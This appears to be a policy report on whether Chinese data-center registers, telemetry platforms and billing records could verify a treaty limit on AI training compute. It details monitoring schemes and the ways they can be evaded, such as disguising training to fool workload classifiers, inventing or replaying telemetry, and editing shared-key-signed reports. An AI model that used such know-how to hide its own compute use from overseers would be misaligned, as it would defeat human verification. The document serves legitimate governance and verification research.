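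The codes would be more useful to a compute agreement as a common reference. If a scheduling record, a bill and a registration entry all carried the same code, inspectors could match them without relying on company names, which are often similar. In the Shanghai list, for example, several of the GDS-branded data centers appear under different subsidiaries.

### Sites, owners, chips and plans

The table scores the register, together with the 2025 survey, against four of the things that a state might have to declare.

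| Item | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Good above 100 racks | Companies enter each center separately, but smaller sites can stay off the register, and notices addressed to companies may not reach military or government sites |
| Owners | Fair | Officials know who operates each center but may not know who owns every chip inside |
| Chip counts | Fair | The survey collected numbers and the domestic share, but the published list of topics omits models and serial numbers |
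| Plans | Good | Project filings and the survey both cover sites that companies have not yet built |

Plans score well because Chinese officials use these records to decide where to put new data centers. However, some planned sites will never open, and others will end up with different chips than planned.

Ownership is harder to establish because many data centers house other companies' equipment. GDS, for instance, leases space to tenants. A landlord knows how much power its tenants use but may not know which chips they install. The 2025 survey went to both data center companies and cloud providers, so a landlord and its tenant could both report the same chips, or each could leave them out, assuming the other had reported them. A declaration would need to name both companies for every site and make one responsible for the chip count.

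## What do the monitoring platforms record about chips, customers and use?

A register describes a data center on the day its operator fills in the form, while monitoring platforms collect data afterwards, as the operator adds chips, signs up customers and runs their jobs. Neither the National Data Administration nor MIIT appears to have published the full list of data that its national platform collects, but a detailed local example is available from Xiamen, in Fujian province. *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), the interface specification for the city's compute scheduling platform, lists the data operators are to send and the format for sending it.

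The specification does not name the agency responsible for it. Xiamen's data administration bureau (厦门市数据管理局) probably oversees the platform, because the specification is on a city government website that also carries the bureau's notices.

### What operators in Xiamen report

Each computing center that connects to the platform sends it a daily report. The report starts with the center's hardware, listing its resource pools (groups of machines that it manages together), the servers in each pool, and every AI card (a circuit board that carries one or more AI chips). For each card, the center gives an ID, the server that holds it, the brand, the model and the rated speed.

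This is more detailed than the 2025 national survey, whose list of topics included chip numbers but not models. With a list of models, a treaty partner could look up the manufacturers' ratings and recalculate a center's capacity. This check would be useful because the specification does not say which numerical precision the speeds refer to. An operator could enter an 8-bit rating for one card and a 16-bit rating for another, even though a card's 8-bit rating is often twice its 16-bit rating. If a manufacturer gives a range, the operator must enter the top of the range.

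The card IDs would be less useful to an inspector. In the specification's examples, they look like database-generated numbers, and there is no separate field for the manufacturer's serial number, so an inspector might be unable to match an entry to a card in a rack. The report also has no field for the center's address, which the city presumably has on file, or for the links between servers. Without information about those links, officials cannot tell from the report which machines could work together on a large training job.

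The center then gives each customer's name, unified social credit code (the number that identifies a registered organization in China) and industry. The industry is a single letter from a national list of 20, so an AI developer would probably share the letter I with telecom carriers and ordinary software companies.

Officials also learn how much computing capacity each customer has, split into Chinese and Nvidia chips. There is no field for other foreign chips, such as those from AMD. The split would help the city track the switch to Chinese chips and could help officials pressure companies that are slow to switch.

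Finally, the center sends 24 sets of hourly readings for each customer. The table shows a simplified record for one customer, using the specification's placeholder values.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Customer | A company in Xiamen |
| Social credit code | 91330101MA2Y3ABCDE |
| Industry | C (manufacturing) |
| Date | July 1, 2025 |
| Capacity | 100 PFLOPS |
| Domestic chips | 60 PFLOPS |
| Nvidia chips | 40 PFLOPS |
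| Hour 1: AI chip use | 85% |
| Hour 1: AI chip memory use | 80% |
| Hour 1: general processor use | 75.5% |
| Hour 1: main memory use | 60% |
| Hour 1: storage use | 45.5% |
| Hour 1: network bandwidth use | 44.5% |
| Hours 2 to 24 | The same six readings for each hour |

This company has the equivalent of about 101 H100s. Its social credit code links the entries in its record, which contain only totals. Each card's entry links to a server and a pool, but not to a customer. Officials can therefore see that the company has 40 PFLOPS of Nvidia capacity, but not which cards provide it.

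The hourly readings have the same limitation. There is one figure per customer for each hour, presumably an average over everything the customer rents. A reading of 85 percent could mean that all the chips were fairly busy, or that most were fully used while a few were idle.

The specification also fixes the type of every resource pool as "public", so it evidently applies to capacity that centers rent out. A company that trains models on its own chips has no customer to report and probably no reason to connect.

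### Rented out or in use?

The daily report includes a "GPU usage rate" (使用率) for the whole center, which the specification defines as the share of capacity that the center has allocated to customers. If a center has 100 PFLOPS and rents out 50, its usage rate is 50 percent, even if customers run no jobs that day. The daily "usage" figure for each customer is likewise the total capacity that the customer rents.

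The hourly readings measure activity. They go by a near-synonym, 利用率, usually translated as "utilization rate", so the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose the center with 100 PFLOPS has two customers. One rents 30 PFLOPS and keeps its chips busy 80 percent of the time. The other rents 20 PFLOPS and keeps them busy 20 percent of the time. The usage rate is 50 percent, but the share of the center's capacity that is busy with customers' work is much lower:

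(30 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2) / 100 = 28 percent

The 28 percent figure is more useful for a limit on training because it is closer to the amount of calculation that customers' jobs could have involved. But it leaves out anything the center runs for itself. If the operator used the other 50 PFLOPS for its own training job, the report would still list that capacity as unsold, and no customer's readings would include the job.

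The specification does not explain how to measure whether a chip is busy. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports the share of time in which a chip was running any program, so a chip can show 100 percent while working far below its rated speed. Any Chinese statistic on compute "usage" that comes without a definition may describe sales rather than use.

### What a signature proves

The center encrypts its report and then adds a signature. Its software makes the signature by combining the center's ID, the time, the encrypted data and a secret key, and running them through SM3, a Chinese hash function. A hash function turns text of any length into a short code, which changes if the text changes even slightly. The platform repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the codes match, the report came from someone with the key, and nobody without the key altered it on the way.

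A false report can still have a matching code, because the center's software compiles the figures before signing them. A center that has 150 cards but enters 100 gets a valid signature. The platform would have to catch the error another way, such as by visiting the site or comparing the report with the center's electricity use.

Because the data center and the platform share the key, staff at either one could write a report and sign it. If China gave foreign inspectors old records, the signatures would not prove that the figures came from the data center rather than from an official who had edited them. A public-key signature would be better, because the center could keep the signing key private and anyone could still check the signature.

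### Contracts and bills

Centers in Xiamen also report their contracts. They send the customer's name and code, the price, the signing, start and end dates, and a description, and they have to upload the contract files. They choose an application from a list of 13 codes, which include transport, manufacturing, health care, finance, farming and ocean industries. There is no code for training a model, so a company that rents chips to train a medical chatbot could enter "smart health care", as could a hospital that uses a finished one. To tell the two apart, officials would have to check the description or the contract, or try to infer the difference from the hourly readings.

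The specification sets out what a connected center sends, but not which centers have to connect. Subsidies may persuade some to do so. Under *厦门市人民政府办公厅关于加快推进智能算力发展和应用的通知* (2024), Xiamen pays up to half of a company's bill for eligible intelligent computing, within a citywide budget of 50 million yuan (about $7 million) a year, but the notice does not link these payments to the platform. Jiangxi, a neighboring province, pays out its compute vouchers (government subsidies for renting computing power) through its provincial scheduling platform, according to *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法*.

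Bills are becoming another source of data on use. In December 2026 MIIT published *工业和信息化部办公厅关于规范互联网数据中心业务计费管理工作的通知*, which requires data center and cloud companies to bill accurately. For intelligent computing, they must count card-hours (one card for one hour) and tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Bills must state the type of service and itemize the amounts used. Provincial communications administrations will look for errors through monitoring platforms, spot tests or companies' own reports. They can order a company to correct its billing, and in serious cases put it on a list of untrustworthy businesses.

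Card-hours are close to the unit that a limit on training would need. A customer that rented 5,000 single-chip H100 cards for 90 days would use 10.8 million card-hours, which would be hard to overlook in a center's accounts. Bills also have a check that telemetry lacks, since customers will complain if a company charges them for too many hours. They have less reason to complain about a bill that is too low, and a company that uses its own chips may not produce a bill.

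MIIT is introducing the billing standards for computing services first in typical regions and plans to extend them gradually to the rest. The notice does not require companies to send every bill to a national database.

### The "1+M+N" nodes

Xiamen's platform belongs to one city, but in its interconnection plan MIIT aims to connect such platforms through a "1+M+N" system of one national node, M regional nodes and N industry nodes. A node here is a platform run by an organization, not a data center. The table shows the six core systems of a regional node, according to MIIT's construction plan.

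| System | What it does | Who builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Service center | Registers suppliers, handles sales and assigns jobs | Companies |
| Identifier management | Issues and looks up the codes for computing resources | Provincial communications administration |
| Resource aggregation | Connects suppliers' machines through standard interfaces | Companies |
| Compute selection | Finds machines and network routes that suit a job | Companies |
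| Operation monitoring | Collects data in real time through identifier gateways | Provincial communications administration |
| Security | Scans for weaknesses and assesses risks | Not specified |

The monitoring system matters most for a compute agreement. The communications administration is to collect information from suppliers of computing power, trading platforms, schedulers, and companies that sell applications such as AI services. It is to do this through identifier gateways, which are connection points that let a platform query a resource by its code and see its current state.

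On paper, this goes further than Xiamen's daily report, because it is continuous and includes the applications. If the resource code also appeared in the scheduling data, officials might be able to follow a job from the customer's order to the machines that ran it. But the construction plan describes the data only as "business information" and does not list the fields, so it is unclear whether the gateways will report individual cards or only the overall state of a large pool. The interconnection plan treated the gateways as technology that China still had to develop.

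Industry nodes serve a single sector, such as finance. Companies build these nodes, which have no identifier or monitoring system of their own and connect to the regional node for supervision. In a notice dated March 19, 2026, Shanghai gave applicants until March 25 to apply to run one (*关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知*). The national node was already running by then. MIIT had approved 17 regional nodes by June, according to 经济参考报's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026), though they may not all have been collecting data.

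### Twelve national standards

The National Data Administration's network relies on a separate set of standards. In January 2026 China formally began work on 12 national standards for it, according to SESEC's *China’s National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards* (2026). SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standards. The 12 projects cover:

- **Monitoring:** interfaces for monitoring computing power (project 20260029) and guidelines for the monitoring and scheduling platform (20260031)
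- **Measurement:** computing power and efficiency (20260033), metering and billing (20260032), and indicators for evaluating resource nodes (20260028)
- **Scheduling and trade:** management and scheduling of resources (20260027), matching buyers with sellers (20260026), and pooling the resources of AI data centers (20260030)
- **Networks and security:** network connections (20260025), public transmission channels (20260034) and security protection (20260024)
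- **Energy:** the share of green electricity in data centers (20260023)

The interface standard matters most because it could settle which data centers across the country send data and in what form, as Xiamen's specification does for one city. Requiring serial numbers or readings from each card would make Chinese records much more useful for a declaration. If the standard required only one total per region, officials could still schedule work but could not use the data to declare individual sites.

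All 12 standards were still drafts in April 2026, when more than 60 experts met in Beijing to review two of them, one on pooling and one on network connections. The letter Z in their full project numbers marks them as technical guidance, which companies are not legally required to follow. SESEC still expects that European companies will have to comply with them to sell in China, and this may happen in practice if buyers write the standards into their contracts.

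*算力监控平台建设技术规范* (2026), a working draft from an e-commerce federation in the southern region of Guangxi, gives some idea of what closer monitoring might involve. Platforms that followed it would record the load on AI chips at least once a minute, along with each task's type, priority and duration. The draft cites MIIT's 2026 order on automated monitoring and a draft of the national platform guidelines. However, it is poor evidence of what the national standards will require, because it is voluntary and seems hastily made (its English title is about clinical examinations).

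MIIT also has its own standards program. In October 2025 it proposed writing or revising more than 50 computing standards by 2027, including some for platforms and interconnection, according to Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Guide for the Development of a System* (2025). The guide to the program was still unfinished in September 2026, when MIIT's chief engineer promised to speed it up, Xinhua reported.

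### What is already running?

Both agencies' national platforms are collecting data before the standards are in place. By late August 2026, the data administration's test platform was monitoring 1.45 million PFLOPS, according to 第一财经, up from 1.37 million in figures People's Daily published in June. The country's total capacity grew faster, so the platform's share of it fell from about 72 percent to no more than 66 percent.

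MIIT's China Computing Power Platform tracks the state of the country's compute in real time, according to 林. It has several billion monitoring records, but that total is a poor measure of coverage because a single cluster of 10,000 cards, with each card read once a minute, would produce about 5.3 billion readings a year.

A public computing platform in Xiamen was renting out capacity by June 2026, according to 海峡导报's *厦门“词元（Token）超市”正式上线*. It is unclear whether this is the platform that the specification describes. The specification is a first version, and some data codes in its examples do not match its own list, so the city may have changed the fields since.

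### Do the two agencies share data?

There is no public evidence that the data administration's platform and the industry ministry's platform share data. The agencies do not mention either platform in their announcements about the other. The agencies could still exchange files privately, and they cooperated with the NDRC on the 2025 survey.

Even MIIT's own systems are partly separate. In August 2026 the ministry encouraged AI service companies to connect to the computing hubs, the interconnection nodes and the China Computing Power Platform, listing the three separately (第一财经, 2026). In January, *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）*, from MIIT's research academy CAICT, had described the country's computing networks as "strips" divided by industry and "blocks" divided by region. MIIT has since connected the provincial platforms to its national one, but this links the regional blocks only within the ministry's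 own system.

The closest thing to a link is in Shanghai, where the city's data bureau has a monitoring and scheduling platform and there is also an interconnection platform for the Yangtze River Delta. The city's June 2026 invitation to suppliers, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*, lets them join both with a single application, but it gives a separate telephone number for each platform and does not mention a common database.

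Separate platforms could help treaty partners if each collected its data independently. If one platform listed 10,000 cards at a site and the other listed 8,000, partners would know to ask about that site. If operators send the same report to both, matching figures would show only that the operators had been consistent.

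## Could those records show outsiders what the chips were used for?

The records could show roughly how much work a data center was able to do, but little about what the work was. The hourly readings that operators send to a platform like Xiamen's are too coarse to separate training from inference. A treaty partner would also have to allow for false readings, because the host government controls the systems that collect and store them.

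### From busy hours to operations

To estimate how much calculation a group of chips did, a partner would multiply four numbers:

operations = number of chips × rated speed × share of rated speed achieved × time

Suppose a data center has 10,000 cards rated at 300 TFLOPS each (one TFLOPS is 10^12 operations per second). It reports that they were busy 85 percent of the time for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. If every busy card ran at its full rated speed, the total would be:

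10,000 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.85 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 operations

The true figure is almost certainly lower than this maximum, because a busy card may spend much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other cards. Baker and colleagues note that chips achieve anything from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of their rated speed, depending on the job, the hardware and the engineering. If the cards averaged 40 percent over the 90 days, which is plausible for a well-run training job, they did about 9 × 10^24 operations. At 1 percent, they did about 2 × 10^23.

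Even the ceiling would be too low if the 85 percent were a rental rate like Xiamen's, which leaves out the operator's own jobs, or if some jobs ran at 8-bit precision.

Without the reading of how busy the cards were, a partner would assume that they ran all the time, and the ceiling would rise only from 2.0 × 10^25 to 2.3 × 10^25. The reading matters much more if a center reports that its cards were busy 5 percent of the time, but that is also when the partner would most want proof.

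### Accounting for the hours

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations. The example data center could have done 20 times that many, so its operator would have to explain what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues describe a method called compute accounting, in which partners check that the declared jobs add up to nearly all the work the chips could have done.

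The simplest method compares the card-hours available with the card-hours that the declared jobs would need. Over 90 days, 10,000 cards have 21.6 million card-hours available. Suppose the operator truthfully declares jobs totaling 9 × 10^24 operations. At 40 percent of rated speed, those jobs need 20.8 million card-hours, or 96 percent of those available. But a cautious partner might think the cards could reach 50 percent. The same jobs would then need only 16.7 million card-hours, and the remaining 4.9 million would be enough for a secret run of 2.7 × 10^24 operations. A modest disagreement about efficiency would therefore make an honest operator look suspicious.

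Training programs also repeat some calculations instead of storing the results, which can save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run is declared at 10^25 operations, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. Partners would have to agree on which figure to declare.

Electricity use is not enough to establish what the chips were used for. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that the energy needed per operation varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format. They calculated that, in the worst case, a trusted power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's maximum output in the declared format. They demonstrated a case of at least 0.41 times that maximum.

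The worst case falls to 0.34 if the partner can re-run the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed, though no method of observing the clock is ready for use. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip, the worst case falls to 0.059. Kimpson and colleagues did not extend these results to whole data centers. If 0.059 applied to the 10,000-card site, it would still leave room for 1.4 × 10^24 operations, more than the draft treaty allows for a single run.

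### How training differs from running a model

During training, a chip runs the model on some data, works backward to calculate how each internal number should change, and then updates the model. Inference needs only the first step. The backward step takes about twice as much calculation as the first, so training needs about three times as much calculation per word or image as inference. The extra steps also affect the chip's memory, communications and power use.

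| Signal | Large training run | Running a model for users | Xiamen's daily report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Holds the model and extra data for updating it | Holds the model and current requests | Hourly average per customer |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy and regular, as chips combine their updates | Usually less regular | Hourly network use, but no data on links between chips |
| Power draw | Rises and falls about once a second | Varies with requests | No field |
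| Job length | Days to months on the same chips | Short requests, although the service may run for months | Contract dates and hourly readings give a hint |

No single signal is conclusive. A company that runs a model on millions of stored documents might keep its chips as steadily busy as a training run would. Still, if thousands of chips showed high readings for weeks, that would be a reason to ask questions.

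### Experiments on classifying workloads

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether software can recognize training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, with up to eight chips in a machine. Their classifier, a program that learns categories from labeled examples, was 98.2 percent accurate at telling training from other work, and at least 99.4 percent accurate on a chip model left out of its examples. It caught only 43 to 87 percent of the hardest disguised jobs when the type of disguise was new to it.

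The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work. A data center with 10,000 cards running only inference would produce roughly 300 false flags at any moment. Inspectors would need to look for many cards flagged together over a long period.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured one Nvidia H200 from the outside, using a current sensor clamped around its power cables. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on AI models it had not seen before. Training's update step was especially easy to recognize because the chip draws less power during it. Attempts to disguise training cut its speed by 28 to 69 percent, and most of them failed.

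Partners could instead check whether a chip is doing what its operator declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by one H200 while it did permitted work, then built a detector that flags anything different. In 23.4 hours of recordings, the detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained forbidden training. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds.

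This approach needs no examples of forbidden work, but it depends on a genuine recording of the permitted work. If an operator tampers with that recording, the detector can miss hidden training with no sign of failure. Kimpson therefore wants the partner to witness the recording and to test the detector with known training jobs. An alarm would mean only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate and which may have an innocent explanation.

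A meter on a building's power supply would be much easier to install than a sensor on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in unison, so their power use rises and falls once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated power data. Their method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The strongest disguise they tried escaped detection for a full day in 13 percent of runs, but in a small-scale test it nearly doubled the compute needed for training. Some other jobs have a similar rhythm and would also set off the detector.

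None of these experiments used Chinese AI chips or a real cluster of thousands of cards. The readings in China's current reports are also too infrequent. In the simulation, the method needed at least two readings a second, and its detection rate fell to 33 percent with only one. Xiamen's hourly averages and the one-minute readings in the Guangxi draft standard would both erase the rhythm. Operators may keep more frequent readings on their own systems, but a partner would have to ask for them.

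### Tools built for an honest operator

China's monitoring platforms are meant to help operators find spare machines and keep them running. *分布式算力感知与调度技术白皮书* (2025), a white paper on scheduling technology by China Tower, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and a research institute in Jiangsu, lists the protections such a system needs. They include encryption, identity checks and traceable logs, which would help against hackers, unauthorized users and disputes over who did what. The white paper does not cover the case where an operator and a government collude to falsify the records.

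Some features that suit scheduling would be harmful in treaty monitoring. The white paper proposes that the software remove abnormal readings, fill gaps in the data, and take readings more or less often as conditions change. Removing an odd reading helps a scheduler because it probably comes from a faulty sensor and could send a job to the wrong machine, but that reading might be an inspector's only evidence of an undeclared job. Treaty partners would need the raw readings, including the gaps.

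Monitoring is cooperative when the sender and the receiver of the data want the same result. A Chinese cloud company and a scheduling platform both want jobs to finish on time. The company might exaggerate its sales, but the platform would soon notice if the machines were not there.

A treaty partner has to consider that the host state itself might want to hide a training run. That state could order changes to the software in its data centers, use the keys that sign the reports, and edit the archive. Agreement between the operator's report, the city's database and the national platform would then prove little, because the same government could have falsified all three.

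Better classifiers would still depend on genuine readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator who controls the software could invent readings or reuse old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if nobody can tamper with the chip's readings, the channel that carries them or the monitoring software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores whether the time a chip takes to finish set tasks could reveal how busy it is, even when the partner trusts neither the chip nor the computer around it. Such tests may help show that a chip is in use, but identifying the work is harder.

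### What a partner could still check

A partner could re-run some of the declared work. Developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model during training. The partner would choose two consecutive copies at random, repeat the training between them on trusted chips, and check whether the result matched the later copy. This would require the saved copies, the code and the data, none of which appear in Xiamen's scheduling records, but the records could provide a list of jobs to choose from.

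Testing a random sample of segments takes less computing than testing them all. Suppose a 90-day run on 5,000 chips saved a copy every hour, dividing it into 2,160 segments. A trusted cluster one-tenth the size would need about 12 or 13 days to test 30 of them. If the partner chose those 30 at random and one-tenth of all segments were false, it would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false segment. If only 1 percent were false, the chance would drop to 26 percent. These odds assume that a false segment always fails the test, and Baker and colleagues say it is still unclear which checks would be enough to rule out faked results.

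Even honestly reported work may not produce exactly the same results when rerun. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training by replaying parts of it, describes exact replay as difficult on systems tuned for speed. Its method compares the changes each training step would make to the model and allows for normal differences between types of hardware. Cryptographic proofs could offer stronger guarantees but still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

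Re-running a declared job can confirm that it is real, but cannot reveal a job that the operator left out. Partners need compute accounting and sensors that the host does not control to find undeclared jobs. A power sensor or a device that samples network traffic can send its readings without going through the operator's software. Both sides would have to inspect the design of these devices, since the host will worry about spying and the partners about tampering.

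The number of devices could be a problem. China's 52 largest facilities have at least half a million AI chips between them, so fitting a sensor to each chip would be a huge project. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Network devices would also have to sample the traffic, because Baker and colleagues estimate that traffic on a single connection between servers could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds.

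Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical restriction that would make classification less important. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Users' questions and the model's answers would still get through, but the much larger updates that chips exchange during training would not. At full rated speed, 128 of the cards from the earlier example would need about 300 days to reach 10^24 operations.

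Each data center could seal its logs by sending the partner a daily hash of its records, which would no longer match if anyone later edited them. The partner would see the records themselves only when it asked for a particular day. The operator could still record false entries, but it would have to commit to them before knowing which days or jobs the partner would check. The hashes would therefore have to be sent before the random selection.

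### Mixed chips, split jobs and customer secrets

Chinese data centers often combine different types of chip, and schedulers convert their capacity to common units to compare machines. This makes capacity easier to sell but hides details needed for compute accounting. Suppose a customer has 200 domestic cards rated at 300 TFLOPS and 40 H100s, and the platform reports that 85 percent of the cards are busy, leaving 36 idle. The busy cards have about 89 percent of the customer's total capacity if all the idle ones are domestic, but only 64 percent if all the idle ones are H100s. Separate readings for each chip model would remove this uncertainty.

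Mixed hardware also makes it harder to re-run work. A partner could buy the same Chinese chips for its trusted cluster, but the manufacturer might have altered them. It could instead ask the developer to adapt the program to other chips, then allow for small differences in the results. It could also simulate the original chip in software, but according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed, this costs on the order of 10,000 times as much as running the chip itself.

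When a job can be split across sites, a partner has to add up the ceilings of all the sites that could share it. A center with 500 of the 300-TFLOPS cards, busy 85 percent of the time, could do just under 10^24 operations in 90 days, which might make it seem too small for a banned run. Ten such centers working together could do almost ten times as much.

Scheduling records could help show what the chips were used for if every part of a job carried the same identifier. The white paper describes systems that divide tasks among sites and move running jobs between regions, and these jobs would be very hard to follow without a shared identifier. But an operator could try to conceal a large run by leaving out the identifier or keeping the job off the platform. To check for this, partners would need independent measurements of the traffic between sites.

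Customers would have reasons to object to this monitoring. Chip readings do not contain a company's model or training data, but Xiamen's reports link the readings to the company's name. A foreign government could use these reports to see when a Chinese AI developer began a large project and roughly how big it was. The host could replace each name with a fixed code, so that partners could follow a customer's use without knowing the customer's identity.

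Sensors can also reveal more than intended. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which physical signals from chips exposed the design of AI models. Their own sensor took 10 million readings a second, but classification worked almost as well after they reduced the data 256-fold. A treaty could therefore limit how fast sensors record, which would probably give spies less to use.

Re-running is the most intrusive check, because the trusted cluster has to hold the developer's code, data and model. The host would have to supervise the building and control what information left it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a less intrusive method, in which secure hardware issues a receipt for each job. Partners could add up the receipts and compare the total with the data center's capacity without seeing the customers' work.

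### Which agreements could use the records?

China's existing records would be most useful for exchanging information. Governments could share monthly figures for capacity and use, and the main danger would be careless reporting or inconsistent definitions. The records could also support a joint research project in which each country contributes compute. Harack and colleagues think partners can already verify agreements to pool AI resources. Scheduling logs and bills could show that China had supplied the card-hours it promised, and the project's scientists would notice if their jobs did not run.

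If the limit on training were very high, the ceiling would help partners decide which sites to check. The United States once required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Even at full rated speed, the 10,000-card data center would need more than a year to perform that many operations, so partners could concentrate on larger sites and on groups of sites that might work together. They would rely mainly on the chip count for this, which they would still have to verify themselves.

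Verifying a limit as low as 10^24 operations would require independent sensors, re-running jobs and accounting for nearly all compute. Chinese telemetry could help inspectors choose which jobs to check, but it could not show that no banned run had happened. Harack and colleagues think such limits could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Until then, a partner accepting such a limit based on China's own logs would mostly be trusting the Chinese government.

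## How accurate are the figures that operators and local governments report?

China's reported national total for AI computing capacity is probably roughly accurate. The March 2026 figure was within 5 percent of the number of chips in China estimated in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part analysis published that spring by the newsletter ChinaTalk. Figures for single cities and data centers are less reliable, because the people who report them often benefit from a higher or lower number and do not all count the same things.

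### Reasons to report too much

Local officials want to look successful. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* set national compute targets for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* compares provinces. Local governments publicize their results. Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports the province's second place in a national index. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, promotes its 125,000 PFLOPS of capacity and its first place for green computing, according to Lian (2026). The city also spends 128 million yuan (about $18 million) a year on the industry, and this spending would be harder to defend if its ranking fell.

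Operators have financial reasons to overstate their figures. Hohhot's budget includes 50 million yuan for compute vouchers, and an operator could collude with a customer to inflate a bill and share the subsidy. Reporting high capacity and heavy use may also help an operator borrow. Bank of China and its partners plan to provide at least 300 billion yuan (about $43 billion) to companies in the computing industry, 经济参考报 reported in September 2026.

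A sponsor with idle machines has an obvious reason to report them as busy, and the temptation is probably greatest at centers that local governments or state investment companies built. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) singles out these centers when describing how widely the load on AI data centers varies.

### Reasons to report too little

Companies that hold restricted American chips may prefer to keep them off official lists. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling such chips is legal inside China. The holders therefore have less to fear from Chinese police than from a leak that helps American investigators find their suppliers. They may also want to please Beijing, which restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. A company could report foreign chips as Chinese, which would leave its total correct but overstate the domestic share.

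Cases outside China show how chips can go missing from records. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. It is unclear how many of the other 50,000 reached China. In another case, American prosecutors allege that a company bought far more servers than it had room for and that most of them went to China.

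Chinese records are sometimes more complete than those of its trading partners. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If smuggling explains the gap, as Epoch AI suspects, Chinese customs recorded goods missing from Malaysia's statistics.

AI developers may also understate how much compute they use. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* raises DeepSeek's stated training time by half, on the theory that Chinese labs want to seem efficient and avoid attention under export controls. This adjustment is based on the author's judgment rather than on measurement.

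Energy rules give operators reasons to understate some figures and overstate others. A small operator could understate its electricity use to stay below the threshold for inspection. Inspectors score a site's efficiency by dividing its total electricity use by the amount its computing equipment uses, so a large operator could improve its score by understating the total or overstating the equipment's use. Overstating the equipment's use would make the site appear to have more servers than it does.

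### How an honest report goes wrong

Suppose a data center has 8,000 AI cards, each rated at 300 TFLOPS at 16-bit precision, and has ordered 2,000 more. Depending on what people count, its capacity could appear in the statistics as any of these figures:

| Method | EFLOPS |
|---|---|
| Installed cards, at 40 percent of their rated speed | 0.96 |
| Installed cards, at their rated speed | 2.4 |
| Installed and ordered cards | 3.0 |
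| Installed and ordered cards, reported by both landlord and tenant | 6.0 |
| The same double count, using 8-bit ratings | 12.0 |

The figure in the second row is the best one to declare, because inspectors can check it from the number and model of the cards. It may still be a poor measure of what the center can do. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs, so developers may get a smaller share of the rated speed from these chips than from Nvidia's.

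Numerical precision can change a figure even more than the table suggests. An H100's standard 32-bit rating is about one-fifteenth of its 16-bit rating, so one EFLOPS could mean about 1,000 H100s or 15,000. MIIT states its national total at 16-bit precision, but local figures are harder to compare. Jiangsu's provincial government reported 88 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, including 66 of intelligent computing, and placed the province among the national leaders. Yet the city of Hohhot alone claims 125 EFLOPS. A difference in precision could explain the gap, so a treaty partner would need to see the precision next to every figure.

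Reported figures can include planned capacity by mistake. The 2025 national survey covered planned and unfinished sites along with working ones, so an entry in the wrong column would count an unfinished site as a working data center. Public announcements also combine finished and unfinished sites. China Daily (2026) reports 50 data centers in Guizhou that have been "built or are under construction", which doesn't show how many are running.

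Utilization figures have a similar problem. A Beijing city government glossary defines a data center's utilization as the share of its racks that are in use, so a rack of idle servers would still count as used. By that measure, the national rate was 71.4 percent in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026).

### Two agencies, two totals

MIIT and the National Data Administration both publish national totals for intelligent computing, which the table lists in order. The September 2025 figure is derived from the 146 percent annual growth reported a year later in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026).

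| End of month | Agency | EFLOPS | Average monthly growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | MIIT | 788 | |
| September 2025 | MIIT | about 1,054 | 89 |
| December 2025 | Data administration | 1,590 | 179 |
| March 2026 | Both | 1,882 | 97 |
| June 2026 | MIIT | 2,185 | 101 |
| July 2026 | Data administration | 2,450 | 265 |
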